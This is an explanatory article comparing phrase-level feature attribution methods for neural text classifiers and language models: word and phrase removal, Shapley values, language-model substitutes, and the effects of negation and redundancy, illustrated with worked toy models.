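# Phrase-level feature attribution for neural text models: word removal, gradients and contextual decomposition compared

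## What is a phrase-level attribution, and what can it tell you?

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output on a single input. They break the input into parts and give each part an attribution score, a number measuring how much that part contributed to the output. In a text, the obvious parts are words. Phrase-level attribution also scores runs of adjacent words as single units, so "never gets boring" can have its own score, which may well be positive even when "never" and "boring" both score negative. Much of the work has used models that classify the sentiment of reviews, because a reader can immediately tell what such a phrase means and compare that with its score.

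### From a text to a number

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative. A text regressor outputs a number on a scale, such as a star rating. For both, a program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the token in all later calculations.

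A classifier's calculation ends with one raw score per class, called a logit, or with a single logit if there are only two classes. A logit can be any positive or negative number. The classifier converts logits to probabilities with the sigmoid function for two classes and the softmax function for more. In an example from *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a model describes a film review by six features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant of 0.1. The review has three positive words, weighted 2.5 each, and two negative words, weighted −5.0 each, which contribute 7.5 and −10. The other four features and the constant bring the logit to 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

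It is easy to see what each feature did in that model because the features enter the sum separately, which they don't in a neural network. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that it is not easy to tell how such networks handle composition, which means building a meaning out of several words. Negation is a standard example.

Early work on phrase scores mostly used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), while Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe the transformer as the standard design for large language models. An LSTM reads the tokens in order and keeps a running memory. At each token it computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The new memory is the old memory times one gate plus new content times another. The gates depend on the current token and everything before it, so one word can shrink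 or erase what another word put into the memory. A transformer instead keeps a vector for every token and updates all of these vectors at each layer, blending in information from other tokens in proportions set by its attention weights.

### Scores, baselines and gradients

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function f that takes an input x and returns one number. That number is the prediction for a regressor and the logit of one chosen class for a classifier. How much a feature contributes to a classifier's output therefore depends on which class is chosen. In a three-class example from Jurafsky and Martin, an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral".

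A contribution also has to be measured against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Sarpong and Commey list the usual candidates, including a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training set and, for text, a paraphrase of the sentence. Many methods divide the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline among the features. If the scores add up to exactly that difference, the method satisfies completeness. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that linear models have a canonical way to divide the difference. In the film review above, with a baseline of zero for every feature, each score is weight times value. The six scores sum to 0.733, which is the review's logit, 0.833, minus the 0.1 that the model gives on the baseline.

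Neural networks have no such canonical split. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. That is poor agreement for scores that are all called "importance". Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things.

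The gradient of a function has one value for each input number, which measures how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly. Developers train networks using the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Attribution methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings, because embeddings are made of numbers that can vary gradually, unlike words.

### Why score phrases at all?

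Word scores are not enough, because a text's meaning also depends on how its words combine. Many sentiment classifiers once counted words and ignored their order. For several years before *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), accuracy on single sentences had not risen above 80 per cent, even with only two classes. To address this, Socher and colleagues parsed 11,855 sentences from film reviews into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase on a slider. Most short phrases were rated neutral, and strong sentiment tended to appear only in longer ones.

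Negation is the clearest reason for this, and its effect is more complicated than a change of sign. Socher and colleagues point out that a "not terrible" film is less bad than a terrible one, but not necessarily good. Contrast is another reason. In a sentence of the form "X but Y", the second half usually gives the verdict, but a reader may still want to know whether the model took the first half as praise. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, give the example of a review that opens with "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and, after the "but", complains about the actress's choices. Idioms are a third reason, since "two", "thumbs" and "up" express praise only when combined.

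### Four kinds of information

Murdoch and colleagues give another example, the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review, which helps to distinguish the things a reader might want from an attribution.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats a score per word as the most common form of explanation by highlighting, and writes it as a list with one number for each token. In a linear classifier that Murdoch and colleagues fitted to Yelp reviews, for example, the weight of "favorite" is in the 93rd percentile, so the word is strongly positive on its own.

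The phrase as a whole is negative, and a score per phrase should be able to register that. The cheap way to get one is to add the scores of the words. Such an additive score holds no information beyond the word scores, whereas a method that treats the phrase as a block can arrive at a different number, even one of the opposite sign. (A score for a phrase is different again from what Sun calls a span interaction, which links two phrases in different parts of the input, such as "the most populous county in the USA" in a claim and "Los Angeles County" in the evidence for it.)

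The sign of a score shows whether the phrase raises or lowers the logit of the chosen class or, in a regressor, the predicted number. Some measures of importance have no sign, including a transformer's attention weights, which people often read as importance scores. Murdoch and colleagues object that these weights do not show which class a word is important for. A large weight on "favorite", for example, is compatible with either prediction.

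Finally, a reader may want to know whether "used to be" changes the effect of "favorite". Such a change is an interaction, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) defines as the part of a group's effect that goes beyond the effects of its members. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* specifies that the term refers to how features behave inside the model, not to how they correlate. "Popcorn" and "cinema" could appear in all the same reviews without interacting, provided that the model responds to each in the same way whether or not the other is there.

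For two words, a standard measure of interaction is the second difference, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define for features that are either present or absent:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Regrouping the terms gives [f(both) − f(first only)] − [f(second only) − f(neither)]. The left bracket is the effect of adding the second word when the first is present, and the right bracket is the effect of adding it when the first is absent. If the two effects are equal, the result is zero and the words do not interact.

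### Two toy models

Two very small models illustrate these differences. Each takes two words as input, coded 1 for present and 0 for absent, and returns one number, where higher means more positive.

The negation model scores the phrase "not good" as f = 2g − 3ng, where n stands for "not" and g for "good". The redundancy model scores two synonyms, such as "superb" and "excellent", as f = a + b − ab, where a and b stand for the two words. If one of the synonyms is already present, adding the other doesn't change the score.

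| Words present | Negation model: f = 2g − 3ng | Redundancy model: f = a + b − ab |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only ("not"; "superb") | 0 | 1 |
| Second only ("good"; "excellent") | 2 | 1 |
| Both | −1 | 1 |
| Interaction | −3 | −1 |

The last row follows from the four above it. For negation the second difference is −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3, and for redundancy it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

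In both models the separate effects of the words add up to 2. The interaction is the joint output minus this sum, and it is negative in both cases. Yet "not good" lowers the output from 0 to −1, while the pair of synonyms raises it from 0 to 1. The sign of an interaction therefore does not show whether the phrase raises or lowers the output, so anyone who needs both has to compute them separately.

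The toy models also show that a single score can't fully describe a word's effect, because that effect depends on which other words are present. "Good" adds 2 to the output when "not" is absent and subtracts 1 when "not" is present. Either synonym adds 1 if it appears alone and 0 if the other is already there. Methods that give each word a single score differ in which part of this information they leave out.

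Trained networks behave in both ways. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed interactions in a network for film reviews, as fractions of the total change in output. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation had an interaction of 0.778. In a review that opens with "A crisp psychological drama", the pair "A" and "crisp" had an interaction of 0.48, although "A" did almost nothing by itself, much like "not" in the toy model. A sentence about "excellent" singers and a "good-looking" diva was closer to redundancy, with an interaction of −0.224 that opposed the words' separate effects. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports the same pattern in DistilBERT, a compact transformer. The more negative adjectives a sentence contains, the less each one adds, because the output flattens out as it approaches its lower limit.

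That flattening can create an interaction in the probabilities when the logits have none. Suppose that two words each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0, with no interaction, so that the four logits are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The sigmoid turns them into probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, whose second difference is −0.28. A reported interaction therefore means little unless one knows whether it was calculated from logits or probabilities. It also depends on the surrounding text, since in a longer sentence all four outputs include the remaining words, and different remaining words could give a different result.

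### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a badly trained classifier ignores "not" and calls "not good" positive. One explanation gives "good" a high positive score and "not" a score of zero. A second gives "not" a large negative score. The second is wrong about the model and hides the fault that an explanation ought to expose, even though most people would find it more sensible than the first.

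In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They think conflating the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

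Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, though the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning. I think this rules out usefulness as a test of faithfulness, whatever its other merits.

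Jacovi and Goldberg also write that word-by-word heat maps rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and both toy models violate it. Word scores may still be useful, because faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input instead of stopping at one counterexample.

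### Three families of methods

Removal methods delete, mask or replace a word or phrase and record how much the output changes. Gradient methods, chiefly integrated gradients, accumulate the gradient of the output along a path from a baseline to the input. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues devised for LSTMs, splits each of the network's internal values into a part due to a chosen phrase and a remainder.

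## What does removing a word or phrase measure?

The removal score of a word or phrase S is the model's output on the full text minus its output on the text without S:

removal score of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

A positive score means that removing S lowers the output. The same definition applies to a phrase, which can be scored by deleting all of it and running the model once more. Leave-one-out is the special case in which S is a single word.

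The output f can be any number the model computes, not just a logit or a predicted rating. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard et al., 2023), for example, extracts recurring concepts from a network's last layer, deletes words or clauses, and measures how much each concept's strength drops.

### From grey squares to erased words

The method comes from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. They covered each part of the picture in turn with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". Since the square hides a patch of neighbouring pixels, these scores were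 closer to phrase scores than to word scores.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to text. Their measure uses the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and expresses the change as a fraction of the original loss:

importance = (loss without the word − loss with the word) / loss with the word

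The paper prints the two terms of the numerator in the opposite order. Scores computed that way could never exceed 1, but the paper's scores go as high as 104, so they must have been computed with the order above.

Dividing by the original loss tends to give the highest scores to words in sentences where the model was already almost certain of the correct label. If erasing a word cuts that label's probability from 0.99 to 0.35, the word's importance is over 100. A fall of the same size from 0.70 to 0.06 gives only 6.9.

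Li and colleagues trained three networks on the sentiment treebank of Socher and colleagues, which has five classes from very negative to very positive. The first was a plain recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order without gates. The others were an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. Their accuracies on whole sentences were 45.3, 50.1 and 52.6 per cent. The importance of "greatest", averaged over the test sentences that contain it, was 0.7 in the plain network, 5.6 in the LSTM and 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM. For "disaster" the figures were 0.02, 3.4 and 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that gates help a network focus on sentiment words. But this formula also gives higher scores to a network that starts out more confident, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

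The loss is measured against the correct label, so a negative score marks a word that pushed the model toward the wrong label. The bidirectional LSTM's most negative score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which is labeled negative. Erasing the word removed 90% of the loss. "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

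Li and colleagues found that some of these errors involve sentiment words that describe the plot rather than the film's quality. Others involve sentiment words that sit next to words that reverse them, as in "smartest bonehead", or inside a contrast, an ironic remark or a phrase like "i should be enjoying this". In nearly all of these cases, the model fails to combine words properly. Leave-one-out is good at finding the sentences where this happens, but it attributes the error to a single word.

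To study longer passages, Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's label. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible sets, too many to check, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second network that decides for each word whether to delete it. If the label changes, the reward is 1 divided by the number of deleted words; otherwise it is 0. The network is also penalised each time its decision switches between neighbouring words in a sentence, which favours deleting whole phrases.

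They tried the search on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words and came with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for rooms, service, location and value. In the four reviews they print, the deleted words are mostly about the right aspect of the hotel. The search had to delete more words to change the prediction of a bidirectional LSTM than that of a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences, and it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. This may be due more to the LSTM than to the search, since the LSTM got only 29.8 per cent of the room ratings right, against 39.4 per cent for the memory network. The search returns a set of words without scores, and a word outside the set may still have had a large effect on the output, even if deleting it wasn't needed to change the prediction.

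### The toy models under removal

The negation model, f = 2g − 3ng, returns −1 for "not good". Without "not", it returns 2, so "not" has a removal score of −1 − 2 = −3. Without "good", it returns 0, so "good" scores −1 − 0 = −1. Without either word, it returns 0, so the phrase scores −1.

The word scores add up to −4, four times the phrase's score. The −1 for "good" correctly measures the word's effect when "not" is present, but the model does not treat "good" as a negative word.

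In the redundancy model, f = a + b − ab, the output is 1 when both synonyms are present. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so each word scores 0. Deleting both lowers it to 0, so the pair scores 1. A heat map of the word scores would be blank, even though the two words account for the entire output.

Both failures occur because leave-one-out, in any two-word model, gives each word the effect it has on its own plus the whole interaction. That is 0 − 3 for "not", 2 − 3 for "good", and 1 − 1 for each synonym. Adding up the word scores counts the interaction twice, so the sum differs from the phrase score by exactly the interaction, which is −3 in the model with "not" and "good" and −1 in the model with the synonyms.

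### Redundancy in real texts

Real texts repeat themselves a lot. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) ran into the problem in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, where they changed f from the classifier's probability to what they call conformity. This is the share of the most similar training examples, judged by the network's internal values, that belong to the predicted class. On the treebank, where sentences average about 20 words, leave-one-out highlighted 3.65 words per sentence with conformity and 5.79 with probability. In some sentences, however, leave-one-out with conformity highlighted nothing of significance. Their example is a review that expresses its praise in four different ways, so that when any one is removed, the other three are enough to support the prediction.

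*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a similar case in a classifier of user requests, whose decision on one request stays the same whichever single word is removed. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how often this happens in long documents that a model reads as images. It first masked the region that annotators had marked as containing the answer, then masked every copy of the same fact. For 41 to 56 per cent of the items, the model kept its answer after the first mask but not after the second.

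A language model may also have learned the fact in training, so deleting it from the prompt doesn't remove it from the model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tests for this by converting the positive leave-one-out scores of k passages into shares of their total. It labels any passage with a share below 1/k as one whose content the model had mainly learned in training. But a passage that only repeats another passage in the prompt will also score near zero and get the same label.

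Redundancy can inflate removal scores as well as suppress them. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that when passages duplicate one another, removal scores concentrate on the question. Deleting the question disrupts the response regardless of the evidence in the passages, so a high score for the question reflects the structure of the prompt rather than the source of the information.

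When a text repeats the same evidence, scoring phrases helps only if one phrase covers every repetition, as it can with two adjacent synonyms. If the same praise appears in the first and last sentences of a review, any phrase containing both covers nearly the whole review.

### Averaging over many removals: the Shapley value

Leave-one-out tests a word in only one situation, with all the other words present. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over many situations. Start from the baseline, add the words one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes as each word arrives. Then repeat this for every possible order:

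Shapley value of word i = average over all orders of [f(words added before i, and i) − f(words added before i)]

The order here is only the order of adding. Each word keeps its place in the sentence.

Two words can be added in two orders. In the negation model, adding "not" first changes the output by 0, and then adding "good" changes it by −1. Adding "good" first changes the output by 2, and then adding "not" changes it by −3. The average changes are (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5 for "not" and (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 for "good". In the redundancy model, whichever synonym comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets 0.5.

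| Word or phrase | Effect on its own | Removal score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| "good" | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 | −1 (sum) |
| "superb" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "excellent" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "superb", "excellent" | 1 | 1 | 1 (sum) |

The Shapley value gives each of the two words half of the interaction, while leave-one-out gives each of them all of it, so the Shapley values satisfy completeness and the leave-one-out scores don't. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the widely used SHAP framework on Shapley values and shows that only one solution within a class of additive explanations has a particular set of desirable properties.

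Because Shapley values are averages, they cannot show that words are interchangeable. A model that added 0.5 for each synonym would produce the same Shapley values as the redundancy model, and distinguishing the two models requires a separate interaction score. Adding up the words' Shapley values is also not equivalent to removing the phrase. The two results agree in the table because each phrase is the entire text. In a longer text, each word's Shapley value also includes a share of its interactions with words outside the phrase, so the sum may differ from the phrase's removal score.

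### The cost of scoring every phrase

Removal takes one run of the model, or pass, for each word or phrase scored, plus one for the intact text. A text of n words has n phrases of one word, n − 1 of two words, and so on up to a single phrase of n words, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. A 20-word sentence therefore has 210 phrases, and a 120-word hotel review has 7,260. Ignoring phrases longer than five words reduces these counts to 90 and 590.

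Exact Shapley values take far more computation, because they require the model's output for every subset of the words. For 20 words, that means 1,048,576 passes. The number of passes also grows exponentially when the units are whole documents, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out. The paper describes the standard workaround, which is to run the model on a sample of the subsets and fit a simple linear model to the results. A smaller sample takes less computation but makes the estimates less faithful.

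### Removal for language-model prompts

Thousands of passes are practical with a small LSTM, but even plain leave-one-out takes a lot of compute with a large language model and a prompt of several thousand words.

Because the output is now a text, f also has to be chosen. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use the log probability of the model's original response. A program deletes a passage and calculates how probable that response is without it, so the model doesn't have to write a new one. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies nearly the same formula, averaged over the tokens of the response, to the record of what an AI agent did and read before a given action.

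Starting with large units can reduce the number of passes. MExGen, a framework from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), scores sentences first, then scores phrases or words only within selected sentences. Suppose an article has 30 sentences of 20 words. Removing each sentence in turn takes 30 passes, and removing each word of the top sentence takes another 20, while removing each word in the whole article would take 600. MExGen also uses a grammatical parser to split sentences into phrases, so it scores only a few sensible phrases instead of every run of words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used this two-step procedure on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

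AttriBoT also discards low-scoring paragraphs before it scores any sentences. Liu and colleagues say this assumes that a paragraph's removal score is close to the sum of its sentences' removal scores. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the correlation between that score and the sum was 0.97.

Both toy models break that assumption, with −4 against −1 for negation and 0 against 1 for redundancy. The high correlation shows that such cases matter little in HotpotQA, where most paragraphs are irrelevant and a few sentences matter a lot. It gives little assurance for a prompt full of repetition. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, both may score near zero and be dropped before their sentences are examined.

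Another approach is to remove several sentences at once. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random subsets of the sentences in a prompt, with every subset equally likely, and records the logit of the original response's probability each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this logit from which sentences were present, and uses the model's weights as the scores. A lasso penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, which suits the task because a response usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 passes were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 99, one per sentence plus one for the full prompt. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) likewise fits an interpretable model to a record of which parts of a prompt were present.

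Random removal handles redundancy better because some samples delete one copy when the other is already missing. Fitting a linear model without the lasso to all four versions of each toy text gives weights equal to the Shapley values, which are −1.5 and 0.5 for negation and 0.5 and 0.5 for redundancy.

With more than two copies, the Shapley value and the linear fit give different results. Suppose any one of four expressions of praise is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding an expression then changes the output only when the other three are absent. Each expression comes first in a quarter of all orders, so its Shapley value is 0.25. But the other three are all absent from only one in eight random subsets, so its weight in the linear fit is 0.125, and the four weights add up to half of the joint effect.

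The remaining option is to keep leave-one-out as the target and approximate it. In a transformer that generates text, the internal values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. AttriBoT can therefore reuse the model's calculations for the text before a deleted passage, which made the computation about 1.6 times faster in practice. It can also run the deletions on a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model being explained, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Combining these shortcuts with the removal of whole paragraphs can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that scoring a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

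*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the number of model evaluations independent of prompt length. The method gives each token a masking value from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked), which scales down the attention other tokens give it. It then writes the output as a Taylor series in these values. Backpropagation gives the first-order terms for all tokens at once, and derivatives along random directions provide estimates of the higher-order terms.

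The guarantee holds if the model is "stable", meaning that the higher terms shrink fast enough. The method then needs a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε to get every leave-one-out value within an error proportional to ε. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

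Their small experiment uses a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 passages, one of which contains the answer. They say that direct removal may be faster at that size. The estimated higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they checked. But even a perfect estimate would only equal the leave-one-out score, which would be zero for each of two redundant passages.

### How much access does removal need?

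Plain removal needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a model whose weights are secret. ContextCite needs the probability of a given response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) needs the probabilities for the entire vocabulary, because instead of deleting a token it averages over every token that could have stood in its place, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Probabilities for the entire vocabulary are easy to get when running a model locally but not through a chatbot or a company's interface.

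MExGen can score removals using only the model's output text. After each removal, the model generates a new response, and a similarity measure such as BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, scores how much the response has changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that BERTScore came closest to reproducing the explanations they got from log probabilities. Text-based scores are somewhat less sensitive, because a removal that makes the original response less probable still scores zero if the model generates the same words.

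Basic word removal doesn't require access to the model's internals, but some refinements do. The method of Liaw and colleagues needs derivatives, and COCKATIEL needs the values in the network's last layer. Integrated gradients and contextual decomposition always require access to the internals.

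## What should replace the removed words, and should their context vary?

A removal score depends on what replaces the removed words, because there is no neutral way to represent their absence to the network.

Deleting a word often leaves a text unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that rates all ungrammatical text as negative. When a deletion makes a sentence ungrammatical, the resulting score describes this classifier's response to bad grammar. For example, the classifier correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" lowers the positive score, but so would deleting any other word the grammar requires. In a negative review, such deletions push the output toward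 the label it already has, so no word seems to matter.

Even punctuation can get a high score when padding replaces the removed token. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that gave its prediction for "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979. The probability fell to 0.890 when padding replaced the second comma.

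The effect can also be systematic. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain-scan classifier that detects a tumour in the intact image but predicts "healthy" when black patches cover only areas outside the tumour. They call this skew missingness bias, and measure it by removing features at random and calculating how much the mix of predicted classes shifts.

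### Ways of leaving a word out

Several common replacements for removed words come from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. Developers then train it further ("fine-tune" it) as a classifier.

| Replacement | What the model receives | Is this found in its training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text, with later words moved up | Only if the shorter text is still normal |
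| Zero vector | An embedding made of zeros | Usually not |
| Padding token | A token that brings short texts up to a fixed length | Yes, but normally after the end of the text |
| Mask token | BERT's marker for a hidden word | In the original training, but not usually in fine-tuning |
| Attention mask | The full text, with other tokens unable to draw on the hidden one | Usually only for padding |
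| Sampled substitute | A text with a different word in the gap | Yes, if the substitute fits |

The names are not always reliable. For instance, the "zero erasure" of Kim and colleagues inserts the padding token, which has ID zero.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared all of these except padding. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on film reviews and on SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens, choosing the same tokens for every method, and measured the loss of accuracy.

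The mask token and the attention mask did the least harm. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same reviews, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask. Sampled substitutes were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how normal the damaged text is to the model. I don't think that works for substitute words, which can carry their own sentiment. If a language model generates four fifths of a review, a positive review may well become negative, and a good classifier ought to change its prediction.

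### Substitutes from a language model

Harbecke and Alt's method, OLM, fills the gap with words that a language model considers likely and averages the classifier's output over them:

score of word i = f(x) − Σ p(w | rest of the text) × f(x with w in place of word i)

The sum runs over the possible substitutes w, and f is the probability of one class. In practice, Harbecke and Alt drew 100 substitutes per word from BERT and averaged the results.

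One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". OLM gives "forced" a high score, but deleting the word or replacing it with a token for unknown words does not. OLM's most frequent substitutes included "familiar" (9 times), "warm" (4), "cold" (3) and "beautiful" (2). The classifier's probability of "negative" stayed at about 1 with "familiar" or "cold" but fell below 0.001 with "warm" or "beautiful".

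Both results are correct because they measure different things. The rest of the review is negative enough that deleting "forced" changes the prediction little, but the prediction does depend on the word being "forced" rather than "warm". A substitution score compares a word with others that could have appeared in its place, so its baseline is a typical word rather than no word.

The two kinds of score can differ a lot. The correlation between OLM and deletion scores across the words of a sentence averaged 0.60 on a task like SNLI, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The low figure for CoLA makes sense, since deleting a word often creates the kind of error the classifier is trained to detect. These correlations don't show which method is more faithful, and Harbecke and Alt say no general test of faithfulness exists.

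They also propose OLM-S, the standard deviation of the output over the substitutes. It does not depend on the word actually present and measures how much the choice of word at that position could affect the output.

Kim and colleagues proposed nearly the same average, which they called input marginalization, with scores in log odds. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, but they found they could skip every substitute with a probability below 0.00001. This left an average of 791 substitutes per position, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation.

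Their method extends to phrases. For two words, BERT gives the probability of a substitute for one word, then the probability of a substitute for the other given that choice. The pair's weight is the product of these probabilities. With 791 candidates at each position there would be about 626,000 pairs, so long phrases need a stricter cut-off or random sampling.

In tests on film reviews, words that human raters had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. However, the scores also depend on the language model. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT's word predictions on film reviews but left the classifier unchanged, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

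### When the substitute restores the meaning

A language model that is good at guessing the missing word will often put it back. Suppose a word adds 2 to the output, and the language model restores it with probability q and otherwise picks a neutral word. The substitution score is then 2 − 2q on average. At q = 0.98 the score is only 0.04, even though the word adds 2 to the output.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that this happens often. On three datasets, BERT's top guess was the original word about 49, 60 and 65 per cent of the time, and in those cases BERT gave it an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The word's score stayed near zero each of the three times Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights, so the score doesn't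 explain any of those three classifiers.

Pham and colleagues also reexamined the evidence that input marginalization beats simpler removal. Kim and colleagues had replaced the highest-scoring words one by one with BERT's suggestions and measured how fast the output fell. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result. When they deleted the words instead, plain deletion did best and input marginalization did worst, so each method did best on the test that removed words the way it does.

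They then tried a test that avoids this bias, deleting the top-scored words from every text and retraining the classifier. The better the scores identify important words, the further accuracy should fall. When they deleted 10 per cent of the words, accuracy was 74.59 per cent using scores from leave-one-out with deletion and 76.22 per cent using scores from input marginalization. At 20 and 30 per cent, the differences were not statistically significant.

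This may be partly because deleting a single word does little damage. It lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on the three datasets, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of the larger loss must come from missing evidence rather than broken grammar, but natural substitutes did slightly and consistently improve LIME, which deletes many words at once and fits a linear model to the results.

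Phrases fall between these extremes. Removing a phrase leaves a larger gap than removing a word, which strengthens the case for a substitute, and the original is harder to guess. BERT can restore "hot" from "air balloons", but if all three words are missing, the people in the sentence could be preparing many other things for takeoff. Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization may be more useful for phrases than for words, but did not test this.

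### Accidents of training

Hase and colleagues point out that, for a given trained model, the change to the input is undoubtedly what caused the output to change. In that sense a removal score is never wrong, but they object that it may not mean what readers think it means.

They imagine a BERT classifier trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the only word with the mask token always gives the same input, so every score is the difference between the classifier's output on a word and its output on the mask token. But the classifier never saw the mask token while learning about sentiment, so its output on that token depends largely on its starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. Each score therefore partly reflects these factors, although readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

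The remedy is to include texts with missing tokens in the training data. For every text in a batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement then made almost no difference. The only significant difference they report was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero vectors with 80 per cent of the tokens removed.

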